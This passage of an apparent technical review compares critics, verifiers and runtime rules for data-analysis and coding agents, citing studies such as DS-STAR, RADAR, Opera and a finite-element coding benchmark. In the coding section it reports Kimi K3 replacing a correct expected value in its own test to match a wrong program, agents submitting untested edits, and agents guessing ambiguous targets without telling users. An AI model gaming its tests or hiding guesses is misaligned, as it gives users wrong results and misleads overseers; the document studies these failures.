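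Even a well-informed critic can do harm if it intervenes in a run that is going well. *From Uncertainty to Action* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026) tested four ways of correcting an agent mid-task. One was a critic that checked the work so far in a restored copy of the environment and either suggested a different next action or stayed silent. On tasks in simulated apps, all four methods lowered the average score of runs that would otherwise have succeeded. On a scale from 0 to 1, the largest average loss was 0.14 for one agent model and 0.32 for the other. Successful runs already had the maximum score, so ordinary variation in how the agent continued could account for some of the fall. A system that learned when to step in, with a limit on how many successful runs it could disturb, raised scores by 7.8 points on average.

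### Planted errors and a generator's own

Planting an error gives the experimenter a known answer but may make the error easier to find. A planted error often conflicts with the rest of the result, which comes from a correct version. It may also be an error that the critic's model would never make, such as 1 + 1 = 3. Errors made from a template resemble each other, which helps a verifier that can recognise the template. Tsui's results are consistent with this. The models often corrected planted errors when the errors came from the user, but corrected at most 10.8 percent of their own leftover mistakes in the same position.

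That comparison exaggerates the difference, since the leftover mistakes remained after one chance of correction and were presumably harder to find than average. Planted errors can also be harder to find than real ones. Song's were meant to be plausible, and a single wrong character in otherwise sound code is easy to overlook. An agent's real failures are often cruder, such as not saving a report. In Sanayei and colleagues' tests, Sauron found about 97 percent of both the planted faults and the real unmet criteria, so those tests gave no sign that planted errors were easier to find.

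A misread request is the hardest error to reproduce by planting. Planting the faulty line from the shop example reproduces the error but not the misreading behind it, which a generator and a critic built on the same model may share. A high detection rate on planted errors may therefore not carry over to errors caused by real misreadings. Giving the verifier written criteria also removes the misreading, because the criteria settle what the request means before the verifier starts.

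Song's own paper gives a small example of real errors in a long document. A fresh session reviewed the draft and found 15 errors, including two serious contradictions between the abstract and the tables. Another fresh session focused on the references and found ten more problems, including seven entries with wrong or invented author names. The first version of the paper still said that the four conditions ranked the same in all three runs, although the fresh-session condition had come first in only one. It also attributed two figures to Tsui that do not appear in Tsui's paper.

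## Comparisons in data analysis: an execution check, a model judge and runtime rules

Comparing whole systems with and without a critic shows what happens after the critic's verdict, including whether the generator can use it, which a laboratory detection rate leaves out. In data analysis, Nam, Yoon and colleagues came close to the comparison this reference is about in *DS-STAR* (2025). They took an agent system in which a model judges whether the work answers the question, and replaced that judgement with a check that the code runs. They also criticise an earlier system, Data Interpreter, for treating successful execution as its only sign of correctness.

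### A verifier that answers yes or no

DS-STAR answers questions about a collection of data files. For each file, an analyzer agent writes a script that prints the main contents, such as the column names, and the system keeps the output as a description of the file. A planner then proposes one simple step, such as selecting a merchant's transactions. A coder turns the step into Python, and the system runs it.

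DS-STAR's verifier receives the question, the plan so far, the code and the code's output, and replies only "Yes" or "No" to whether these are enough to answer the question. After a "No", a router either asks for another step or names an existing step as wrong. If it names step 3, the system deletes step 3 and everything after it, and the planner continues from step 2. Nam and colleagues chose deletion because a model that tried to correct the faulty step often made it too complicated, and the router then rejected it again. The cycle ends when the verifier replies "Yes" or after 20 rounds. If it reaches the limit, DS-STAR answers with whatever it has.

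In DS-STAR, a separate debugger handles exceptions. It receives the failed code, a shortened error message and the file descriptions, which list the real column names it often needs to correct a wrong one. DS-STAR therefore has an execution loop inside its critic loop, as TopOptAgents does. But the Critic in TopOptAgents explains the fault and suggests a correction, while DS-STAR's planner receives only the question, the file descriptions, the remaining plan and the latest output.

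The verifier's "No" can also mean that the work is unfinished. The first step is deliberately too small to answer most questions, so many rejections mean only that more steps are needed. The number of rejections therefore does not show how many errors the verifier caught.

### Six rounds on one question

Nam and colleagues published a log that shows both kinds of rejection. The question in the log is how much more the merchant Rafa_AI would have paid in fees in February 2023 if the rate in fee rule 17 had been 99. Each fee is a fixed amount plus the rate times the transaction value divided by 10,000.

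In the first two rounds, the system selects the merchant's February transactions and calculates the original fees. The verifier reasonably rejects both results, since neither answers the question. The third program recalculates all the fees with the new rate and subtracts the old total. The verifier rejects this too, and the router marks step 3 as wrong.

The fourth program selects only the transactions that rule 17 covers. It multiplies their total value, €686.48, by the change in the rate, 99 − 60, and divides by 10,000 to get €2.68. The verifier outputs "No", and the router deletes the step. The fifth program repeats the same arithmetic using the total from the previous output, and the verifier rejects that too. The sixth calculates the old and new fees on these transactions and subtracts one from the other. The fixed amounts cancel, so the answer is still €2.68, but the verifier approves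 it.

The last program was better in one respect, because it read the conditions of rule 17 from the data instead of copying them from the plan, but it still produced €2.68. The verifier therefore either rejected a correct figure twice or approved an incorrect one on the third attempt.

### Successful execution as the only check

That question comes from DABStep, a benchmark of 450 questions about payments data, 72 easy and 378 hard. The answers are secret, and an official server marks submissions. Nam and colleagues tested several versions of DS-STAR on it, all using Gemini 2.5 Pro except where the table names another model. The counts below are calculated from their percentages.

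| Version of DS-STAR | Easy questions right (of 72) | Hard questions right (of 378) |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 63 (87.50%) | 171 (45.24%) |
| Successful execution as the only check | 60 (83.33%) | 131 (34.66%) |
| No router, so steps are only added | 57 (79.17%) | 151 (39.95%) |
| No file descriptions | 54 (75.00%) | 102 (26.98%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B as the verifier | 60 (83.33%) | 161 (42.59%) |
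| Verifier sees only the question and plan | 60 (83.33%) | 166 (43.92%) |

With successful execution as the only check, the system answered 40 fewer hard questions and 3 fewer easy ones correctly. The drop of 3 could easily be chance, but the drop of 40 probably is not. *Which Part of the Context Layer Does the Work?* (Ye, 2026) gives a sense of the noise by reporting two nearly identical runs of a different agent on the same benchmark. Their results differed on 94 of 401 questions, but the changes went in both directions, so the totals differed by only 10.

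The verifier does not account for all 40 questions, however. The version with the execution check also wrote its whole plan at once, while the full system chose each step after seeing the output of the last. Planning step by step probably reduces mistakes even if nothing reviews the work. The router would also have had little to do without a verifier, because it acts only after the verifier answers "No". A fairer test would keep the step-by-step planning and let the planner decide when it had finished, but Nam and colleagues do not report one.

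The last row of the table suggests that planning matters a good deal. When the verifier saw neither the code nor its output, the system answered only 5 fewer of the 40 hard questions correctly. Such a verifier can detect that the plan leaves out part of the question, but not a faulty line of code or an impossible number. It is hardly a critic under the definition used here, since it never sees the result. When Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, replaced Gemini, the system answered 10 fewer hard questions correctly. Both drops are within the ordinary variation between runs.

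Nam and colleagues conclude from these small losses that the verifier works well with different models and prompts. The losses could equally mean that the verifier's judgement of the result contributes little. In both versions, the router still saw the output and could delete a faulty step, and without the router the system answered 20 fewer hard questions correctly. Being able to go back and replace a step may therefore matter more than having the verifier read the code.

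### Rounds, cost and other benchmarks

Hard questions took an average of 5.6 rounds, and easy ones took 3.0. More than half of the easy questions needed only the first plan, but 98 percent of the hard ones needed at least one more round. Accuracy rose as Nam and colleagues raised the limit from 5 rounds to 20. This is consistent with a system that builds its answer one step at a time, since a low limit can stop it before it finishes.

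DS-STAR averaged $0.23 and 176 seconds per question on ten development questions, compared with $0.09 and 73 seconds for ReAct, a simpler agent that alternates between reasoning and running code. Most of the extra cost comes from the file descriptions, which appear in many of the prompts. There is no cost figure for the version with the execution check, so it is unknown how much the verifier costs or whether spending the same money on extra attempts would have helped more.

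The ablations cover only DABStep. The full system beat its strongest competitor by less than 5 percentage points on each of three benchmarks. It scored 45.2 percent against 41.0 on DABStep's hard questions, 44.7 against 39.8 on KramaBench, and 38.5 against 37.0 on DA-Code. KramaBench has 104 questions and often requires the agent to find the right files among many, while DA-Code has 500 data-science tasks. The strongest competitor on both was DA-Agent, which runs code and reads the output but has no separate verifier.

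### The same system with another model

In September 2026, Yan and colleagues tested DS-STAR with the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash on all three benchmarks, which have 1,054 tasks in total. DS-STAR used its verifier in every run. As reported in the section on audits, 405 of the 580 runs that scored zero were silent errors. Another 84 runs delivered nothing.

The 405 include answers that DS-STAR delivered without the verifier's approval because it ran out of rounds. The count also misses some silent errors in runs that earned partial credit, because the audit covered only runs that scored zero. Still, it shows that a verifier that reads the question, code and output can leave many wrong answers for the user to find.

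DS-STAR's advantage over DA-Agent also depended heavily on the model. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, DS-STAR had answered 45.2 percent of the hard DABStep questions correctly and DA-Agent 22.5 percent. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the scores were 22.8 and 20.1 percent. On KramaBench with the more recent GPT-5.6 Luna, DA-Agent scored 0.610 and DS-STAR 0.530. Yan and colleagues were testing a competing system and may not have set up DS-STAR as well as its designers would have. Even so, the gain from DS-STAR's verifier in one experiment does not reliably predict the gain with another model.

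### Two rankings and 25 rows

The competing system, RADAR, has no model that judges the finished answer. It makes the agent do its analysis through eight types of operation, such as loading a table, inspecting a column, running a database query or submitting an answer. For each operation, the agent has to specify the input tables and a name for the result. RADAR records information from each operation, including the number of rows and the values in a column, and checks later queries against these records.

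One task asks for two top-five rankings side by side. The correct table has five rows, each pairing the entries with the same rank. One of the other agents joined the rankings without specifying which rows belonged together, so the database paired every row of one with every row of the other, producing 5 × 5 = 25 rows. The query ran, and the result looked like a normal table.

When RADAR's agent tried the same join, a rule rejected the query before it ran. The rule applies when a query combines two tables that each have several rows and gives no condition for pairing their rows. The agent must either supply a condition or state that it wants every combination. Here, the agent paired the entries by rank.

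RADAR can apply this rule without interpreting the question. It needs only the number of rows in each table, which it has already recorded, and the general knowledge that people rarely want every combination. DS-STAR's verifier might detect the 25 rows afterwards, but it would have to identify the problem without a rule for it.

RADAR checks filters in a similar way. Suppose a query selects rows where the country is "United States", but the table uses "USA". The query would run but return no rows. If the agent has already listed every value in the column, RADAR can reject the query and show the agent the values that exist. If the agent has seen only a sample, RADAR lets the query run, because "United States" might occur in the rest of the column. This should reduce false alarms, but some wrong filters will pass.

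In less certain cases, such as an empty result that may be correct, RADAR reports the values involved as advice and lets the agent decide what to do. In another example from Yan and colleagues, an agent joined two tables and lost a year that was missing from one of them. RADAR's record of the agent's inspection showed the missing year and led to a repair.

RADAR also skips its checks on a query when they don't recognise the query's structure. A query that makes valid use of the wrong column will pass. The average from the shop example would also pass, because the amount column exists and the calculation involves no join or filter.

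### Which errors the rules removed

With RADAR, silent errors over the 1,054 tasks fell from 405 to 289, and runs that delivered nothing fell from 84 to 24. The score on DABStep's hard questions rose from 22.8 to 47.1 percent. On the easy questions it fell from 86.1 to 80.6 percent, a loss of 4 questions out of 72. That loss is too small to attribute to the rules, although a high starting score means there are more correct answers that the rules could turn wrong.

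These comparisons also reflect RADAR's different way of exploring the files, which records where each piece of evidence came from and how much of the source the agent has seen. Yan and colleagues therefore ran two ablations.

| System | Silent errors (of 1,054 tasks) | KramaBench | DA-Code | DABStep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DS-STAR | 405 | 48.4% | 46.4% | 32.9% |
| RADAR | 289 | 72.3% | 52.9% | 52.4% |
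| RADAR without runtime validation | 377 | 64.6% | 50.6% | 42.2% |
| RADAR without its exploration stage | 409 | 61.6% | 48.9% | 44.2% |

Without runtime validation, there were 88 more silent errors. This is better evidence for the rules than the comparison with DS-STAR, because the model and the rest of the system stayed the same. But it doesn't test the rules alone, because the same switch also turned off RADAR's advice and its automatic repair of failed queries, which is part of an ordinary execution loop.

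Without the exploration stage, the count was even higher, although the rules were active. The agent started with only basic information about the files to guide its choices, and less recorded evidence may have been available to the rules.

Yan and colleagues sorted the silent errors by cause and reported each cause as a percentage of the tasks on which the system delivered a result. Transformation errors, such as the bad join, fell from 12.4 to 3.7 percent. Errors of scope or selection, such as using the wrong data or the wrong period, fell only from 17.6 to 15.6 percent.

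This means that transformation errors fell from about 120 tasks to 38, and scope errors from about 171 to 161. Roughly 82 of the 116 silent errors that disappeared were transformation errors. The share of scope errors among all silent errors rose from 42 to 56 percent.

This is to be expected from rules that compare an operation with the data. They can flag a join without a condition whatever the question was, but detecting that a query selects 2019 when the user wanted 2020 requires comparing the query with the request. A model can make that comparison in principle, but scope errors were still DS-STAR's most common kind of silent error, even though its verifier had both the question and the code.

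With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, RADAR also cost less than DS-STAR to run on all of KramaBench ($1.16 versus $3.47) and took less time per task (an average of 89 seconds versus 307). These differences reflect the whole design, not just the rules, but they show that a system can check for silent errors without being slower or more expensive than one that uses a model as a judge.

### Ambiguous questions

Some of the remaining scope errors may come from ambiguous questions. *Are We Asking the Right Questions?* (Gomm, Wolff and Hulsebos, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks for the average summer temperature in Copenhagen. The system has to decide which years to include and which months count as summer. Several choices would be reasonable, but a benchmark with a single official answer marks all but one of them wrong.

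Gomm and colleagues used a language model to classify up to 500 questions from each of 15 benchmarks, and an expert checked some of the classifications. Few of the questions had only one reading, and especially few did in complex benchmarks such as DA-Code. Most of the benchmarks nevertheless accept only one answer. However, the classification assumed that the system would have to find its data in a huge, unknown collection. A question such as "what was the average price?" is too vague to answer in that setting but may be clear to an agent given one file with one price column. The result therefore probably overstates the ambiguity that DS-STAR and RADAR faced.

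Other counts suggest that ambiguity plays a smaller role. *ELT-Bench-Verified* (2026) examines 660 columns that agents got wrong when building data tables. It attributes 33.0 percent of the mismatches to the benchmark, but only 4.8 percent to ambiguous descriptions. In one of these cases, the agent defensibly chose the 2009/2010 season, while the official answer used 2010/2011. An audit like RADAR's could record this as a scope error. *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?* (2026), which presents a 104-question benchmark, attributes disagreements over its datasets and questions almost entirely to ambiguous wording, but it doesn't show how many agent failures have the same cause.

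The human experts in KramaBench's own study scored 0.768, not far above RADAR's 0.723 with DeepSeek and 0.738 with GPT-5.6 Luna. If experts disagree with the official answers on nearly a quarter of the benchmark, some of those answers may be debatable, though the experts could also have made mistakes. Their scores varied widely by field, with 1.000 on the biomedical questions and 0.583 on archaeology.

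### Conventions that the manual explains

The evidence that ambiguity is not the main problem is better for DABStep. Many of its hard questions depend on conventions in a long manual that comes with the data. For example, a fee rule that leaves the field for credit cards blank applies to both credit and debit cards.

In one question that Ye examined, the user wants the average fee the card scheme NexPay would charge for a €50 credit transaction. An agent that selects only the rules marked "credit" gets 0.353053. Also including the rules with a blank field gives the correct answer, 0.352294. Both queries run, and the results differ by only about 0.2 percent, so a critic could not find the error by checking whether the number looked plausible.

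Ye tested how much the conventions matter by changing what an agent could read. Given only the table structure, DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered 22.6 percent of the hard questions correctly. With the entire manual in its prompt, it answered 42.9 percent correctly. When it could instead look up the conventions one at a time, in entries Ye wrote from the manual and the data's other documentation, it answered 56.6 percent correctly. A version with the same lookup tools but empty entries scored 22.6 percent, so the tools alone did not help this model.

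These scores are probably a few points too high, because Ye had to reconstruct the benchmark's secret answers. The agent and questions also differed from those in the RADAR experiment, so the 56.6 percent can't be compared closely with RADAR's 47.1. But the conventions had a large effect, and the agent had no critic.

Ye also turned the written conventions into fixed database calculations. These reproduced the reference answers to all 176 questions they covered, just over half of the hard questions in the experiment. An agent can derive a definite answer to each of these questions from the documentation and the data, so unclear wording doesn't explain wrong answers. Even with the lookup tools, DeepSeek-V4-Flash correctly answered only 62.7 percent of the ones it was tested on.

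The manual leaves a few points open. For example, it explains what a blank field means, but not the empty list that the data use instead in fields that contain lists. Ye treated the two as equivalent. Reversing that choice changes the answer to 87 of the 97 questions in one group. An agent could work out how to treat empty lists from the data, without asking the user.

DS-STAR's verifier also has a weakness in checking these conventions. Its prompt contains the question, plan, code and output, but not the manual or the file descriptions. If the coder overlooks the rule about blank fields, the verifier has no other source for it. The router receives the file descriptions but not the code. Giving a critic the relevant convention alongside the code might therefore help more than using a stronger model. Ye found that supplying the whole manual is not always enough. On questions that required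 six particular conventions, DeepSeek's queries contained all six 9 percent of the time with the manual in the prompt, and 65 percent of the time with the lookup entries.

### When only the user knows

Some questions can't be settled from the data. Stoisser, Boubnovski Martell and colleagues (2026) created such cases deliberately in *Ambig-DS*. In one task, the agent was originally told to predict the number of bicycles hired, which was recorded in a column called "count". They renamed the column "val_1", added a plausible false target called "val_2", and told the agent to predict "value", so nothing in the request or the data identified the right column.

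Across 51 tasks of this type, five models chose the wrong target in 39 to 63 percent of runs, about what guessing between two equally plausible targets would produce. More seriously, the agents almost never told the user that they had guessed. Even when an agent's working notes acknowledged the ambiguity, its final answer rarely flagged it in a way the user could act on (at most 4 percent of the time for any model).

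When the agents could ask one question before starting, and another model answered it truthfully, the wrong-target rate fell to between 2 and 24 percent. But the agents were not reliable at deciding when to ask. In a second set of 61 tasks, where Stoisser and colleagues removed the description of how the result would be scored, GPT-5.4 never asked when its prompt discouraged unnecessary questions. When prompts encouraged questions, agents asked about things already specified in the request.

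A critic can't recover the right target in these tasks either, but it could find the choice in the working notes and require the answer to mention it. None of the five agents had such a critic. The artificial tasks also don't show how common this kind of ambiguity is, or how many of RADAR's 161 scope errors were unavoidable. On DABStep, at least, missed conventions seem to be a bigger problem than questions with no definite answer.

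### Timing and content

RADAR's rule about joins acts before the query runs, yet it catches an error that would never raise an exception. RADAR therefore does not fit Park and Chung's contrast between checks for errors during generation and a critic of the finished result. The examples in this table show that the timing of a check and the type of error it targets are separate choices.

| When the check happens | Does it run? | Does it break a known rule? | Does it fit the request? |
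|---|---|---|---|
| Before execution | A parser | RADAR's rule about joins | The Validator in TopOptAgents |
| On an intermediate result | An interpreter's error message | RADAR's report on an empty result | DS-STAR's verifier in its early rounds |
| On the finished result | A check for missing output files | AutoSiMP's greyness index | The Critic in TopOptAgents |

Early checks stop later steps from building on a mistake. Once the join has turned the two rankings into 25 rows, any total or average calculated from them will probably be wrong, and a critic at the end has to trace the fault back to the join. But a rule that checks one operation at a time can't detect that the agent has left out an operation the question required. DS-STAR's verifier can detect this from the plan alone, which may be why it did nearly as well without the code and the output.

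## Comparisons in code: separate testers and critics for coding agents

DS-STAR's verifier reads an analysis and its output but calculates nothing itself. When the result is a program, a second agent can run it on new inputs and compare the answers with what the request implies. In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (November 2026), Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune tried this after studying how coding agents fail when they check their own work.

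### Wrong programs that passed their own tests

The study's 17 tasks come from finite element analysis, which divides a structure into small elements and calculates how they move and deform under load. Each task specifies the inputs, outputs and equations in detail. A program succeeds if its results match those of a reference program on inputs the model cannot see.

Six models attempted every task five times in each of two agent programs. SimpleAgent, which Hamdi and colleagues wrote for the study, is close to a bare execution loop. The model can run Python, is instructed to test its work, and can submit once its latest code execution has ended without an error. OpenHands is a general-purpose coding agent with more tools. Of the 1,020 attempts, 926 ended with a submission, and 249 of those submissions (27 percent) were wrong.

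Language models sorted these 249 failures by what was wrong with the agent's checks, and one failure could have several causes. The most common cause was weak coverage, which appeared in 73.1 percent of the failures. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol tested a program that simulates vibrations only on a perfect cube, and the program failed on a distorted shape. In 70.3 percent, the agent relied on generic checks that a wrong program can also pass, such as whether a matrix was symmetric.

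In 28.5 percent of cases, the tests contained the same error as the code. In a task about how metal hardens as it deforms, Kimi K3 misinterpreted a material parameter in both its program and the calculation of its tests' expected results. The program passed those tests but failed four of the benchmark's five checks. In 12.0 percent of cases, the agent changed a test, or its interpretation of the result, to fit the program's output. In a similar hardening task, one of Kimi K3's tests contained the correct stress, but its program produced a different value. Kimi K3 replaced the correct value in the test with a calculation that matched the program, then submitted the program unchanged.

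In another 15 cases, some of which also had other faults, the agent edited the program and submitted the new version without retesting it. Fourteen of these were in SimpleAgent, whose only condition for submission is that the latest run ended without an error.

The percentages are rough because the three models that judged each case agreed on the complete set of causes in only 104 of the 249, and a fourth model decided the rest. Hamdi and colleagues also did not classify the successful runs. Weak tests may be nearly as common there, so the figures don't show how many failures better tests would have prevented.

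### A tester that cannot see the source

These failures led Hamdi and colleagues to split SimpleAgent into a coder and a tester. Both receive the specification, but they have separate conversations, so the tester never sees how the coder arrived at the program. The tester can run a compiled version but can't read the Python. It therefore has to work out the expected results from the specification.

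The coder may run its own code up to three times before it must hand over a version. The tester then writes and runs tests and sends back a written explanation of what seems wrong. The coder sees this explanation and the names of the failing tests, but not the tests themselves, so it can't easily write code that merely satisfies them. The tester keeps its tests between versions and can add, rewrite or remove them. Only the tester can approve the submission, which prevents the coder from making a last untested edit.

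AgentCoder's test designer also worked without seeing the code, but its loop stopped once every test passed. The tester here can write harder tests after the code passes, and it also acts as a critic by giving written feedback.

In one run, Claude Fable 5.1 wrote code for a task about rubber-like materials and GPT-6 Astra tested it. Fable had checked its first version against a case with a known answer, in which the whole material stretches evenly, and the largest error was about 1.4 × 10⁻¹¹. Astra tried other loads and other arrangements of elements, and 7 of its 15 tests failed. Astra's feedback led Fable to correct the matrix of derivatives that the solver uses to find each next step, which reduced the failures to 4.

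Astra then tested what happens when the entire boundary shifts by the same distance. Nothing should stretch, so a point in the middle should move by that distance too, but in Fable's program it did not. Fable traced the fault to a wrong derivative in the formulas that describe movement inside an element. The third version passed all 27 tests Astra had written by then, as well as the benchmark's own checks. Fable's original test was accurate but could not expose either mistake. However, Fable had solved the task alone in four of five attempts without running any code.

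### Succeeding three times out of three

Hamdi and colleagues mainly compare systems by Pass³, the probability that three attempts at a task all succeed, which they estimate from five attempts. If three of the five succeed, only one of the ten possible groups of three is all successes, so Pass³ for that task is 10 percent. A measure that required only one success in three would give 100 percent, because every group contains at least one. Pass³ therefore suits someone who will use a program without being able to tell whether it is right.

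| System | Correct programs (of 85) | Pass³ |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, single response | 70 | 68.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, single response | 74 | 79.4% |
| Astra as coder, Fable as tester | 79 | 88.8% |
| Fable as coder, Astra as tester | 75 | 84.7% |
| Claude Opus 5, single response | 67 | 65.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 in SimpleAgent | 73 | 77.1% |

Both pairs had a higher Pass³ than either model's single responses. But with Fable as the coder, the number of correct programs rose by only one, with three successes gained across two tasks and two lost across two others. The pair solved 14 tasks every time, compared with 13 for Fable alone, but this improvement in Pass³ came almost entirely from how the failures were distributed across tasks. The nine additional successes with Astra as the coder are better evidence that the arrangement helps.

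These results do not show how much the tester contributed. The single models answered in one response and could not run their code, whereas the pairs had both code execution and a tester. Hamdi and colleagues never ran Astra or Fable alone in SimpleAgent, which lets a model run code without a tester. Opus 5 gained six correct programs and 11 points of Pass³ that way, as the last two rows of the table show. But Pass³ fell slightly for two of the six models given execution, so we can't subtract Opus's gain from Astra's to isolate the tester's effect.

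The pairs also had a larger token budget, with up to two million tokens per run across both agents, while a single model gave one response. Some of the gain may come from combining two models with different knowledge. Hamdi and colleagues call the experiment exploratory and recommend comparing the pairs with single agents on the same token budget.

The testers approved 16 wrong programs out of 170, 15 of them for two tasks. One task requires the formulas of a particular triangular element, and the testers approved eight wrong programs for it in ten runs. In a separate experiment, both models wrote tests for this task that accepted the reference program and rejected every faulty version the researchers had prepared. The prompts in that experiment specified what each test should check, whereas the tester in a pair has to decide for itself. Sauron had a similar advantage in the laboratory tests,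 where it received written criteria.

### Interrupting an agent while it works

Bug reports and feature requests usually describe what a program should do in less detail than a finite element specification does, and an agent may take a hundred steps to respond to a single report or request. *Opera* (Mei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a critic that follows such an agent throughout its work.

In Opera, a critic reads the agent's record as the work proceeds and can insert short notes into it. The critic cannot run commands or open files. It reviews the record every five turns, or every ten on longer tasks. It also reviews the record after repeated or failing commands, a long stretch without a successful edit, a claim that the work is finished, or a final submission. Most reviews produce no note. Many happen before there is a finished result and so fall outside this report's definition of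 a critic, but the review of the final patch fits it.

Each of the critic's notes covers one problem, cites the evidence, proposes a correction and states a test for deciding when the problem is gone. Before the agent sees a note, a separate call to the critic's model audits it and can only accept or reject it. The audit checks whether the evidence supports the diagnosis and whether the correction is necessary. A second audit lets the critic close the note only when the record shows that the problem is gone. In the meantime, the critic may improve its advice but can't change the test. The fixed test matters because an agent can follow the advice and still have the problem.

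In one example, the agent had to make the web browser qutebrowser show a clearer message when an external program failed to start. The agent attached the message to an error called `WriteError`, but a missing program produces `FailedToStart`, so the code would have run but still shown the old message. The critic noted this before the agent had run any test, and told it to move the message. A later test showed that a hint was still missing, so the critic updated its note. It closed the note after a test with a nonexistent program produced the right text. Without the critic, the agent had failed this task in all three attempts.

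All six cases that Mei and colleagues describe in detail are successes. In one, the note made the agent run a check it had skipped. The check passed, and the patch stayed the same.

### What the audits add

Mei and colleagues tested Opera on three benchmarks. Terminal-Bench 2.1 has 89 tasks that an agent carries out from a command line, and DeepSWE has 113 long programming tasks. The third is a set of 100 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, with corrections based on OpenAI's audit of that benchmark's faulty tasks. The table gives the average share of tasks solved, with Qwen3.8-27B as the coding agent's model and GPT-5.6 Sol as the critic.

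| System | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | SWE-Bench Pro | DeepSWE |
|---|---|---|---|
| No critic | 65.9% | 75.3% | 32.4% |
| Agentic Rubrics | 71.9% | 78.3% | 39.5% |
| Opera without audits | 68.5% | 78.3% | 36.9% |
| Opera | 73.8% | 79.3% | 41.3% |

The agent without a critic could already run its code and read the errors, so the comparison directly tests what a critic adds to an execution loop. Opera gained 4.0 to 8.9 points. Without the audits, it lost about two-thirds of the gain on Terminal-Bench and half on DeepSWE. On SWE-Bench Pro, removing the audits made a difference of one point, well within the variation between runs.

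The Agentic Rubrics row is the most relevant to critics of finished work. The method writes up to eight requirements for the task and scores the patch against them, only when the agent tries to finish or stops making progress after its last edit. It achieved at least three-quarters of Opera's gain on every benchmark. Mei and colleagues had to adapt it from a method for choosing among finished patches, so another version might do better or worse. Still, a check near the end seems to provide much of the benefit.

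Part of the gain may have come from GPT-5.6 Sol being a stronger model than Qwen3.8-27B, since its reviews could have contained information the agent lacked. This cannot explain the whole gain, because Qwen's score on DeepSWE still rose by 6.2 points when it acted as its own critic, compared with 8.9 points with GPT-5.6 Sol. However, the critic's reviews used extra computation, and Mei and colleagues did not give the agent without a critic an equal amount for further attempts.

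Weaker agents depended more on which model was the critic. Qwen3.5-9B gained at least 12.4 points on Terminal-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro with GPT-5.6 Sol as critic, but at most 2.7 when it criticised itself. It solved no DeepSWE tasks with any critic. With a critic, stronger agents solved more tasks they had never solved alone, but they also failed more often on tasks they had always solved. Mei and colleagues suggest that stronger agents follow advice more readily, whether or not they need it.

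### Accurate warnings that do harm

Mei and colleagues added the audits partly because of a result in *The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak and colleagues, 2026), which trained a small model to predict whether an agent would fail. Given one failing run and one successful run, the model rated the failing one as riskier about 94 percent of the time. When it predicted failure during a run, the system either undid the agent's last action or added a warning.

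On a question-answering benchmark, these interruptions reduced the success rate of the model MiniMax-M2.1 from 64 percent to below 39 percent, whichever kind of interruption the system used. GLM-4.7 lost between 0 and 4 points on the same questions. In a household simulation where agents nearly always failed, the interruptions helped by up to 2.8 points. These tasks did not involve coding, and the warnings did not specify what was wrong, so the result is weak evidence about specific advice. It does show that accurate detection is not enough if the agent responds badly to being interrupted.

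### Small critics for larger agents

A critic can be smaller than the agent it advises. In *Steer, Don't Solve*, Gandhi, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained models with 4 and 8 billion parameters to advise six coding agents, most of them much larger. Every 5 or 10 steps, the critic looks for 12 kinds of error, such as repeating a step or misunderstanding the problem, and gives a sentence or two of general guidance. Its prompt forbids including code or commands in the guidance, because a small model is likely to get those details wrong.

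The critics first learned to imitate Claude Opus 4.6. The 4-billion-parameter critic then trained on pairs of its own critiques, from which a judge had chosen the better one for correctness and clarity. On the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, the best trained critic for each agent raised that agent's score by 5.6 to 16.0 points. GPT-OSS-120B, for instance, went from 20.4 to 34.8 percent. A critic can also save money by shortening the agent's work. Qwen3-Next-80B cost $0.08 per task on its own and $0.03 with the 8-billion-parameter critic, including the cost of the critic.

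GLM-4.7-Flash gained the most, rising from 21.6 to 37.6 percent, but the critic also raised the share of runs in which it submitted a patch within its budget from 36.0 to 83.4 percent. By subtraction, the number of wrong patches it submitted rose from about 72 to 229. The critic reminds agents to submit when they are running short of steps, so it helped GLM finish more tasks correctly but also replaced many visible failures, where no patch was submitted, with wrong patches that are harder to notice. GPT-OSS-120B is better evidence that the critic improved the work itself, because it already submitted a patch in 95 percent of runs without the critic. With the critic, it also edited at least one of the right files far more often.

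Poor advice from critics harmed the agents' work. An untrained 4-billion-parameter critic lowered GPT-OSS-120B's score from 20.4 to 16.8 percent, or 18 fewer tasks solved. When the untrained 8-billion-parameter critic reported an error, it nearly always said that the agent had not verified its work and should run a test script. In one run, no such script was ready. The agent stopped correcting its own mistakes to follow the advice, and submitted a corrupted file.

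The problem persisted after training. After the first stage of training, a judge found that 18 percent of a sample of the small critic's guidance pointed in the wrong direction, and another 53 percent was right but too vague. On one task, a trained critic made much the same demand 13 times, and the agent stopped acting on it.

Gandhi and colleagues also let Claude Opus 4.6 give detailed advice, including code. Qwen3-32B's score rose from 8.8 to 40.6 percent, compared with 26.8 percent when Opus gave only general guidance. But in 23 of 50 tasks they examined, the agent copied more than 30 percent of the lines in its final patch from the critic, so the critic was solving the task for it. On another task, Opus suggested two approaches without choosing between them, and the agent wrote 46 lines based on the wrong one.

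Results are harder to interpret when a strong critic is paired with a weaker generator, as in most of the Opera comparisons. A higher score may mean that the critic detected an error, or only that the critic, as the stronger programmer, supplied the solution. This problem doesn't arise in Opera's self-critique results or in systems where the critic only describes the fault.

In *SWE-Review*, Wang, Chen and colleagues tested a design closer to the critic loop defined here. Their reviewer examines a finished patch and returns feedback for the next version. All three generators they tried resolved a larger share of issues with this feedback. *SWE-Review and the Closed-Loop Imperative* (2026), a blog post about the work, puts the largest gain at 29.4 points. That figure is a poor guide to the typical gain, particularly since the generators differed in ability and a weaker generator leaves more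 errors to fix.

### Critics in commercial products

Companies already use critics of this kind. *Meet Jules' sharpest critic and most valuable ally* (Korevec, Hassen and Zhang, August 2025) describes one that Google added to Jules, its coding agent. Before Jules submits a patch, the critic reads the patch and its description in a single pass. It flags problems and returns the patch to Jules rather than editing the code itself, and it can then review each new version until it finds nothing to flag.

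Google says the critic can catch errors such as a patch that passes every test but fails on other inputs, or a change that compiles but silently drops a required field. The announcement includes no data on how often the critic finds such errors or how often it rejects good patches.

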